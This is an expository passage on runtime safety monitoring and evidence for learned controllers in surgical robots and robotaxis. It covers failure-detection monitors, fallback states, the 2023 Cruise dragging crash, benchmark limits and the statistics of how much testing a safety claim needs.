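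If the monitor returned control to the learned controller at the same distance that triggered the takeover, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. A higher threshold for the return, say 4 mm, avoids this. In the traditional arrangement, the trusted controller stays in charge after a takeover (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Their *Neural Simplex Architecture* returns control and also retrains the learned controller after it proposes an unsafe command. The retraining doesn't weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the monitor and the trusted controller.

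The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, with a fixed roll and pull-up as its backup. It also reports that engineers disagree about whether they must verify the backup in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

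The switching rule is usually the hardest part to design, because switching too late is dangerous and switching too early wastes the learned controller's abilities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends basing the rule on fast reachability calculations. These still need a system model, so the monitor has to use some other signal to detect when that model has failed.

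### What the monitor can watch

| Quantity | In surgery | In driving | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin to a safety constraint | Distance to a vessel | Gap to the car ahead | Useless if the software has not located the vessel or car |
| Prediction error | Tissue does not follow the gripper | The car slows less than expected | Appears only after something has gone wrong |
| Out-of-distribution input | Blood on the lens | An unfamiliar road marking | Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless |

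Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a monitor based on prediction error in camera images. They trained a network only on successful demonstrations to predict which images are likely to come next, given recent images and the robot's next four commands. The monitor scores how unlikely the actual image is. For each task, they set the alarm threshold to the highest score from 19 successful runs of the policy. By the ranking argument of conformal prediction, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of causing an alarm.

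The tests covered two simulated tasks and two with a real da Vinci Research Kit, in 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The failures included dropped needles, slipping rings, restrained tissue and frozen cameras.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, camera on the instrument arm | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Same, without knowledge of the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
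| Unfamiliar image or robot position, same camera | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Prediction error, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Disagreement between three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model, camera on the arm | 17.8% | 16.2% |

Disagreement between policies was poor at detecting failures, partly because a policy can be confident while the physical action goes wrong. In 20 runs where a needle slipped in the gripper, disagreement flagged none, while the new monitor flagged all of them using the camera on the arm.

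The drop to 46.2% with the fixed camera matters for surgery because an endoscope usually has its own arm and may not get as close to the instrument tip. The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of failures. Of the 320 failures, 230 were induced, and the monitor detected 98.7% of those but only 87.8% of the natural ones. All the demonstrations came from one operator, and the tissue was synthetic.

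An alarm also counted as a detection if it came any time between the start of the failure and the end of the run. The average delay for detected failures was 0.98 seconds, ranging from 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens to 3.44 seconds for a needle that started in an unfamiliar position.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Calibrating a monitor on successful runs limits false alarms but cannot guarantee that the monitor detects failures, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out. Guaranteeing detection would require examples of failures or assumptions about what they look like. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) adds that even the limit on false alarms holds only approximately for tasks not used in calibration.

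Lowering the monitor's alarm threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, using a robot that pulled chicken and beef tissue into a target shape. Five networks proposed each movement, and the monitor checked whether their disagreement shrank enough at the start of the task. If it didn't, a person took over the rest of the task by remote control.

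The robot alone would have succeeded in 19 of 40 trials (47.5%). With a threshold on disagreement about position, the robot and the person together succeeded in 38 (95%). The monitor missed 2 of the 21 failures and raised false alarms in 4 of the other 19 trials. A second threshold, on disagreement about rotation, reduced the misses to 1 but increased the false alarms to 9.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what a false alarm costs. Thompson and colleagues reason that it may distract a surgeon and cause a failure elsewhere. If this happens with probability p, the expected number of failures in the 40 trials is

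position only: 2 + 4p
both thresholds: 1 + 9p

The second threshold is therefore worth adding if p is below 1 in 5, but more than half of these trials would have failed without help. If only 1 in 100 tasks would fail, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, p would have to be below about 1 in 550.

Rare failures also make most alarms false. If 10 of 1,000 tasks fail, Huang and colleagues' best monitor would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 25 false alarms. To reduce false alarms, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proposes raising an alarm only if the input looks unfamiliar and the policy's commands are also uncertain. Requiring two signals can make a monitor miss many more failures. When Huang and colleagues required alarms from both cameras, the false alarm rate fell from 2.5% to zero, but the monitor detected only 45.6% of failures.

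### Uncertainty and a safety constraint in suturing

A monitor and a safety filter can protect against different errors, so it makes sense to use both. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) did so for surgical needle insertion in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*. They trained an ensemble of diffusion policies on about 100 simulated demonstrations. The robot follows the average of the policies' predictions, and a statistical test checks whether the policies disagree unusually strongly compared with normal runs. If they do, the surgeon should take over.

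The second protection is a barrier function that keeps the needle tip inside an ellipsoid around the stitch, so that the robot can't tear the wound by pulling the needle out:

h(x) = 1 − (D_x²/a² + D_y²/b² + D_z²/c²)

Here D is the tip's offset from the centre, and a, b and c are the ellipsoid's half-lengths. If a is 10 mm, h is 0.36 when the tip is 8 mm from the centre along the a axis, and zero at 10 mm.

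| Simulated disturbance | Runs | Response of the uncertainty test |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 12 | Dropped at step 8, flagged at step 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Flagged throughout |
| Suture pad moved before insertion | 9 | Not always flagged; the policy often adapted |
| Suture pad moved after insertion | 27 | Flagged at around step 70 |

Empleo and colleagues give no overall detection rate, false alarm rate or success rate. Their graphs use the highest uncertainty across all runs of a scenario, so a single uncertain run could produce a flag. The 22-step delay for the dropped needle may have occurred because the gripper or the suture pad largely hid the needle from the camera.

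The tests did not include a takeover, because the policy continued after each alarm. The simulator was too slow to run the barrier function live, so the researchers applied it afterwards to a recorded path, where it kept the tip inside the ellipsoid. The study therefore supports each protection separately but doesn't show that the two work together. The journal version is *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning Framework for Robotic Suturing* (2026).

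### Whether a safe state exists

Once the monitor raises an alarm, the trusted controller needs a safe state it can bring the machine to. For a car, this is called the minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the name overstates the requirement, because the stop must reduce the risk of a crash but need not minimize it.

A car that stops in a freeway lane can be hit from behind. An accident analysis filed by Cruise (2024), which then ran driverless taxis, gives typical reaction times of 2 to 3 seconds for drivers who meet an unexpected hazard at night. At 30 m/s, a driver behind the stopped car would travel 60 to 90 metres before braking and another 75 metres while braking at 6 m/s². A driver who recognises the stopped car from less than about 135 metres away has to swerve or hit it.

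Cruise therefore ranked its cars' responses by how much driving ability a fault had left.

| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Continue until the end of the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| Ability to drive at risk | Pull over at a safe place beside the road |
| Main driving system partly lost | Slow gradually and steer away from places such as junctions |
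| Main driving system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

A surgical robot can stop almost immediately, but the patient's body keeps moving. Suppose a needle is halfway through tissue that shifts 6 mm with each breath. If the arm holds the needle rigidly, the tissue pulls against it and may tear. If the gripper opens, nobody controls the sharp end. Letting the instrument follow the tissue with limited force would be better, but that requires force measurements that many robots lack.

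If the robot freezes during bleeding, it may leave a vessel open, and a gripper that is already pinching the vessel has to keep holding it. The right fallback therefore depends on the step of the operation, and an alarm that reports only that something is abnormal is not enough to choose one. Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The table combines Koopman's timeline with the investigation documents, including an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are in seconds relative to when the robotaxi hit her.

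| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest a collision, which the robotaxi's software does not consider |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
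| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| By 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 metres from its first stop |

The pull-over was a safety manoeuvre meant to take the car out of traffic. After a collision, the software chose a response by estimating where the impact had occurred, using the positions it had tracked just before. At that moment, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the relevant laser sensors. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a pull-over rather than an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map made the software treat that position as unacceptable.

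Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction that contributed to the crash, so a monitor that checks only for broken parts would not have helped. The software already treated every struck object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so better pedestrian recognition would not have changed the choice of manoeuvre. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The dragging ended because the wheels did not turn as expected, which is a simple form of prediction error. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

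Analysts disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, since people typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. But it also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. Koopman argues that a computer should be held to that faster standard, because the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions. There is less disagreement about the dragging. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because it could make a car pull over when the car should stay still.

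### How long a human takeover takes

If an instrument moves at 20 mm/s and the surgeon takes 0.7 seconds to react, the instrument travels 14 mm before the surgeon acts. Adding the monitor's average delay of 0.98 seconds, from Huang and colleagues, brings the total to about 34 mm. The instrument would have to move at no more than 1.2 mm/s to keep this distance below 2 mm. Where stopping is safe, the robot should therefore stop first and then call the surgeon.

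A car at 30 m/s covers 300 metres during a ten-second handover. Exponent's reaction times for an expected hazard correspond to only 33 to 48 metres at that speed, but they are for people who are already driving. A driver who has looked away must first work out what is happening. The automated system has to keep driving safely until then, so a handover cannot be the response to a sudden failure.

Experience does not necessarily make people intervene sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot as it navigated several maps. Novices waited for obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling near a wall, while familiarity with the robot led people to give it more time to recover by itself. Waiting is useful if the robot is merely stuck, but in surgery it could delay a takeover until it is too late to help.

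In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (August 2026), Heather Agler of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists the main risks of autonomy. Agler warns that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. Clinicians may also defer to a machine that is wrong, which is known as automation bias. People who interact less with a device can lose track of what it and the patient are doing, which makes them less able to intervene.

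Alarms can make these problems worse. A surgeon who relies on them may treat silence as proof that nothing is wrong, although even Huang and colleagues' best monitor missed 14 of 320 failures. Frequent false alarms may instead lead users to stop trusting the system and ignore it, which Agler calls automation rejection. One possible remedy Agler lists is human factors testing, which studies how people use a device. Takeover tests would have to include failures that the surgeon doesn't expect, since someone waiting for an alarm will probably react faster.

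### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its operator may help remotely. Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, did not supervise each car continuously. After the San Francisco crash, they connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened through a slightly delayed feed. By then the car was already pulling over. At freeway speed, it would have travelled up to 150 metres before they connected.

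Remote assistance is therefore better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether a stopped car may move again. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. Waiting can block traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism over earlier stranded cars may have influenced Cruise's design. Remote staff also need clear duties. There is no sign that Cruise's staff contacted the emergency services. A bystander had called within two minutes of the crash, and at eight minutes rescuers used the car's communication system to ask the staff to keep the car still.

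Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. This is plausible because someone who reacted two to three seconds after the impact would have intervened within about 1.2 seconds of the car moving off again, and the pull-over lasted seven seconds.

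## What benchmark results show, and how much testing a safety claim needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It lets researchers compare controllers under equal conditions, and a rising score usually means real progress. A safety claim, however, is about how often a system causes harm in use. Harm is much rarer than a failed task, and many benchmarks do not measure it.

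### What surgical simulators score

Researchers often test learned surgical policies in SurRoL, an open-source simulator of the da Vinci Research Kit. The simulated robot picks up a needle, passes it from one gripper to the other, or moves a small block between pegs. A run succeeds if the object reaches its goal before the time limit.

*Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent scores. Its network predicts the next endoscope images together with the robot's next movements. It first learns from surgical video that has no record of the robot's commands, then from 10,000 simulated demonstrations. Each result comes from 100 episodes.

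| Policy | Pick up needle | Move block | Pass needle between grippers | Pass block between grippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical WAM, with video | 99% | 86% | 62% | 64% |
| Surgical WAM, without video | 96% | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| DEX | 98% | 77% | 56% | not tested |
| π0.5, a general robot model | 8% | 36% | 12% | 33% |

The 20-point gain from video on the block task depends on when training stopped. The network with video scored 86% after 80,000 steps but only 34% after 120,000. The network without video kept improving and reached 79% after 160,000 steps. Their best scores differ by 7 points, which could be chance.

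None of these scores measures what the instrument touched during the task. In Hu and colleagues' filter experiments, DEX usually picked up the needle but nearly always hit the protected sphere.

The tasks above involve no organs. *SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated liver, kidney and veins to SurRoL and tested four vision-language-action models, which turn an image and a written instruction into movements. Each model had 50 trials at each of eight tasks. The best score was 78% for picking up gauze and 72% for clipping the correct vessel segment, but 10% for picking out a needle among distractors. It was 2% for stopping a bleed by placing gauze on it, the task closest to real surgery.

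π0.5 scored 8% on simple needle picking in both studies, while Surgical WAM scored 99% in one of them. Training data may explain part of the difference between the studies' best results, since Sun and colleagues had only about 800 demonstrations for all eight tasks.

SurRoL's physics engine handles rigid objects much better than soft ones, so Sun and colleagues replaced simulated contact with a rule that attaches the object to the gripper once their positions and motion meet certain conditions. The rule makes simulated grasping more realistic, but a benchmark score that relies on it cannot show whether the gripper would crush tissue or let it slip.

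The gap between performance in simulation and on hardware varies widely. Shahid and colleagues found only seven studies that tested the same policy in both settings. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

### From practice models to tissue

Moving from a plastic practice model to real tissue can cause a similar drop, even on the same robot. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies to pick up a needle from a suture pad and to cut a clipped duct on an artificial gallbladder, then tested them on animal tissue with 20 trials per condition. The policies often made depth errors or approached the wrong tube.

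Adding surgical videos to the training data, with the instrument's motion estimated from the images, raised the average success rate for cutting by 42 percentage points on normal gallbladders and by 23 points on unusual ones. The gain on the needle task was 29 points on pig liver and gallbladder. Doubling the number of demonstrations on the suture pad instead improved the score on the pad slightly but lowered it on tissue, so a team that measured only the pad score would have chosen the worse policy for surgery.

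Chen and colleagues also used a stricter scoring rule than SurRoL's. They stopped any run that seemed likely to damage the tissue and counted it as a failure, and a cut succeeded only if it damaged nothing else. This rule is much closer to a safety measure, although it relies on the judgement of the person watching.

### STAR, and SRT-H on eight gallbladders

Autonomous suturing of living bowel predates all these learned policies. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched pig intestine in open surgery by 2016 and through small cuts in 2022. The 2022 operation was the first autonomous robotic keyhole surgery on a live animal, though New Atlas calls it the first autonomous robot surgery on one. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, STAR followed plans and rules written by engineers and used a special endoscope to track fluorescent markers on the tissue.

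SRT-H, the gallbladder system of Kim and colleagues, needs no markers. It runs on an ordinary da Vinci robot with added wrist cameras and was trained on about 17 hours of recordings. The test covered 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder, placing each clip and cutting each tube, and SRT-H completed all of them on all eight pig gallbladders.

ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, or nearly 50 times in the whole test. In one video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the upper level of the policy redirects it to one. This upper level issues an instruction every three seconds. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper level chose the next step correctly 97% of the time, recognised whether a correction was needed 95% of the time and picked the right correction 70% of the time. A wrong correction usually did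 no harm because another followed three seconds later. A later instruction can correct a missed grasp, but it cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct.

The result also depended on some help from people, who loaded clips and swapped instruments, as a surgical nurse would, while SRT-H paused. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved the instruments less, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. For that comparison, the researchers altered the instruments so that neither the robot nor the surgeon clipped or cut the tissue. Because the organs were outside the body, the test could not include bleeding, the emergency in which the robot's slowness would matter most.

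### Live animals, but not yet people

A scoping review published in 2023 found 129 studies of AI applications for use during robotic surgery, none of them a clinical investigation in humans. Of these studies, 116 used simulations or artificial materials, nine used animal tissue outside the body and four used live pigs.

Learned policies have since operated on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a diffusion policy on these demonstrations and ran it on four other rabbits, using two industrial arms and a live electrosurgical tool. The surgeon placed the instruments and supplied the policy with the current phase of the operation.

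The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds of autonomous motion. In the fourth, a safety limit on the joints stopped an arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. The shaft stayed within 0.84 mm of the pivot at the incision, against a limit of 5 mm, and the cutting jaw was closed whenever the policy switched on the current.

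This is probably the strongest surgical result of 2026 for a learned policy, because it involved a real cut in living tissue. But the surgeon still made a central decision, which was to identify the current phase of the operation. The software meant to do this agreed with the surgeon in only 24.6% of control steps. In simulation, the policy lifted the appendix in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 31% when given the software's estimate.

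In another widely reported result of 2026, two humanoid robots took part in gallbladder removals on two live pigs (*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, 2026). Surgeons operated the robots throughout, according to Cockerill (2026) in *World First*, so the result does not demonstrate autonomy.

### Copying a recording is not the same as performing the task

In open-loop testing, researchers show a policy recorded situations and, without carrying out its commands, measure how far they are from the expert's. In closed-loop testing, the policy's commands control a simulator or a real machine, so they change what happens next.

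Yee and colleagues found that a policy can imitate a surgeon more closely while violating a safety limit more often. They trained several versions of their policy, letting progressively more layers of its image network adapt to the surgical data. The average difference from the surgeon's movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but in closed-loop simulation, the share of runs in which an instrument strained too far against its port rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, so the 95% intervals are wide (1–28% and 44–86%), but they don't overlap. Counting violations alone would not have been an adequate test either, since a policy that does nothing never strains against the port.

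Driving researchers had met the same problem earlier. Suppose a human driver passed a parked van on the left. A policy that waits behind the van is safe but gets a large error, while one that follows the human's path but half a metre closer to the van gets a small error and scrapes it. Small errors can also add up. A policy that steers 5 cm too far towards the kerb every half second is always 5 cm off in an open-loop test, because the test puts the car back on the human's path each time. In closed loop, it would be 2 metres off after 20 seconds.

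In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) measured the disagreement by scoring planners from 0 to 100 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| Planner based on hand-written rules | 42 | 92 |
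| Rules, with a network that adjusts the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human's path | 100 | 80 |

The network in the first row received no information about other vehicles, yet it had the best open-loop score of any planner. The third planner drives as well as the second because the car replaces the later part of each path before reaching it, so that part affects only the open-loop score. The last row shows a weakness of closed-loop testing, which is that the score depends on a model of how other people drive. The human's real path scored only 80, partly because the simulated drivers did not behave as the real ones had.

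### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Closed-loop testing from camera images is expensive because the simulator must draw what the car would see from every new position. NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a compromise. The policy sees real images once and plans four seconds of driving. The software then moves the car along that plan while all other road users follow their recorded paths. The score is

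NC × DAC × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Here NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. A plan that passes both, makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks on the other measures scores 0.92. A plan that hits a pedestrian scores zero, even if it closely resembles the human driver's.

The human drivers scored about 95 out of 100, a leading camera-based policy scored 84 in 2024, and several passed 90 in 2025. A network with no camera, which received only the car's own motion and an instruction on whether to turn, scored about 66. Much of the score therefore comes from situations in which a reasonable continuation of the car's current motion is enough.

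NAVSIM cannot measure what happens after a policy's first mistake. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial images from positions near the recorded path, so the policy also has to plan from places the human driver never was. The resulting scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

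Bench2Drive (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a fully closed-loop benchmark that uses the CARLA simulator and 220 short routes, five for each of 44 situations such as a cut-in or an emergency vehicle. Its first results again showed that a low path error does not guarantee good driving. The planner UniAD had an average path error of 0.73 metres and completed 16% of the routes, while TCP had an error of 1.70 metres and completed 30%. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raised the completion rate to 67%.

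Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about crash rates on real roads. The routes are about 150 metres long, so all 220 together cover only 33 km. They are useful because they concentrate difficult situations, but they do not measure how often those situations occur or how a policy handles situations the benchmark leaves out.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a perfect run would have a probability of only 5%:

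(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

SRT-H's results on eight gallbladders are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The rule of three gives 37.5% because it is an approximation that is less accurate for small samples.

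Counting steps instead of organs does not help. Eight procedures of 17 steps make 136 steps without a failure, which gives a bound of 2.2% per step. But a procedure succeeds only if all 17 steps do, so the bound per procedure is still 1 − (1 − 0.022)¹⁷, or 31%. Steps on the same organ are also not independent, because anatomy that makes the first clip difficult probably makes the second difficult too.

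For the rabbits, the bound on the failure rate depends on which operations count as trials. With one failure in four operations, the failure rate could be as high as 75%. If only the three operations in which the policy moved the instruments count, it could be as high as 63%. The study shows that a learned policy can do the operation, but it isn't meant to show how reliably.

Small samples also make rankings unreliable. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four policies that grasp a surgeon's trailing thread, with 20 trials each. The best succeeded in 15 and the worst in 10. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time, and such a gap is more likely between the best and worst of four. The most frequent error, misjudging depth, appeared in all four policies and is a more reliable finding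 than their ranking.

*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) reports ten trials for each of six camera movements on an artificial patient. Three movements succeeded in every trial, but their failure rates could still be as high as 26%. Levelling the horizon succeeded in five of ten trials, so its success rate could be from about 19% to 81%.

Suppose surgeons injure the main bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and a company wants to show that its robot does so no more often. It needs about 1,000 operations without an injury, or about 1,580 if one injury occurs. The patients would also have to resemble those the robot will treat later, including the inflamed and unusual cases that surgeons tend to leave out of early trials.

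### Where 275 million miles comes from

Deaths on the road are so rare that the same calculation gives enormous distances. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's death rate per mile is λ, the probability of no deaths in m miles is e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% gives

m = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

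A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. More frequent events need far fewer miles.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one that would show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they allow no deaths at all. A car exactly as safe as a human would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time. Most good cars will be involved in some deaths, if only because other drivers hit them, so the company has to estimate a rate instead of waiting for a perfect record. For an estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence, the number of deaths N must satisfy

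1.96 / √N = 0.2

which gives N = 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale. Their calculation assumes nothing about how the car works, which is a strength but also the reason it requires so much driving. By contrast, a proof that a car always keeps a safe following distance could show before any test driving that some kinds of crash are very unlikely, as long as its assumptions about braking and sensing hold.

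### Simulating the rare cases on purpose

Most miles are uneventful, so a simulator can save time by creating danger more often than it occurs and correcting for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of a situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Each simulated crash then counts with a weight of f(x)/q(x), and the estimated crash rate is

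(1/n) × the sum of f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all runs that end in a crash

Suppose a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly at 1 in 100,000 crossings, and the car hits 2% of these pedestrians. The true rate is 2 collisions per 10 million crossings, so ordinary testing would take about 500 million crossings to produce 100 collisions. If the pedestrian steps out in half of all simulated crossings, 10,000 runs would produce about 100. Each simulated collision is weighted by the real probability of stepping out divided by the simulated one, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated rate is then 100 × 0.00002/10,000, or 2 in 10 million, which matches the true rate.

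*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains the simulated drivers around the vehicle being tested to create dangerous moments, and reports that this speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

Using fewer runs gives a valid estimate only if certain assumptions hold. If pedestrians step out three times as often as they do under f, the true collision rate is three times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. Simulated pedestrians must also move like real ones and look the same to the sensors. The simulator must include every kind of failure that matters, because a situation with q = 0 adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs in reality. A simulator that ended each run at the first impact would have missed both the Cruise car's failure to recognise a person beneath it and the dragging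 that followed.

Road operators and car companies can measure f for common events, such as cut-ins or hard braking. Surgery has no comparable record of how often a vessel runs in an unexpected place and how the tissue around it behaves. Yee and colleagues built their simulated organs from depth images of rabbit tissue but gave them typical stiffness values instead of fitting these to the specimen. They used the simulator only to choose between policies, which is sensible because a simulator can rank two policies correctly even if its failure rates for both are wrong.

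### Waymo's crash rates and the human baseline

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for researchers to compare some of their crash rates with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this for 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
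|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any reported injury, between vehicles at junctions | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment, between vehicles at junctions | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few, but even its lower end is a substantial improvement. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than it was for human drivers. On its safety website, Waymo later extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

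The result depends on which human drivers the robotaxis are compared with. A national average would be misleading because the robotaxis drove in a few cities with mild weather, and the study left out motorways. Kusano and colleagues therefore used crashes involving human drivers on similar roads in the same counties. But within a county, robotaxis spend more time in busy centres than most drivers do, which would make an unadjusted comparison unfair to Waymo.

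Differences in reporting also affect the comparison, because Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the regulator, while people often don't call the police. The study assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Suppose the police record 3 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and the robotaxis have 0.8. The reduction is 73% without the correction and 82% with it. The choice of correction changes the figure but could not by itself produce a difference this large.

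Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with a human-driver baseline from the insurer Swiss Re. Property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower. Against newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Newer cars are a harder baseline to beat because part of a robotaxi's advantage over the average car comes from being new.

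One objection to both studies is that Waymo employees were among the researchers. Outsiders can repeat much of the comparison because the crash reports are public, but the mileage comes from the company. Koopman objects that the miles are still too few to settle whether the system reduces deaths. Even 127 million miles without a death would leave an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but a system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare, deadly failure that human drivers do not.

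An average over all crashes can also hide failures of that kind. The number of injury crashes doesn't show whether a car blocks a fire engine or passes a stopped school bus. Recalls and incident reports, which regulators handle, cover such behaviour better than crash rates do.

### What a software update does to the record

A robotaxi's software changes often, and a new version may be worse in some situations even if it is better on average. Adding up miles from different years ignores these differences between versions.

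Pooling crash records across software versions can hide a new version that is less safe than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. Older versions of the software drove 120 million miles at a rate of 0.02 per million, and a new version has driven 7 million miles at 0.3 per million. We would expect 2.4 crashes from the old versions and 2.1 from the new one. That is 4.5 crashes in 127 million miles, or 0.035 per million, so the pooled record makes the software look more than five times as safe as human drivers.

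Restarting the mileage count with each software version is statistically sound but slow. To show a rate below 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, the new version would have to drive 15 million miles without one. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would need seven and a half weeks, and the company may have changed the software again by then.

In practice, a company has to argue that some of the old evidence still applies. Most of it probably still applies after a change to the map of one district, but not after the company installs a new network for detecting pedestrians. The company can rerun the new version on recorded incidents, release it to a few cars first and track warning signs that occur often, such as hard braking. These checks can quickly show whether the new version is much worse, but they are weak evidence about a rare failure that no earlier version had.

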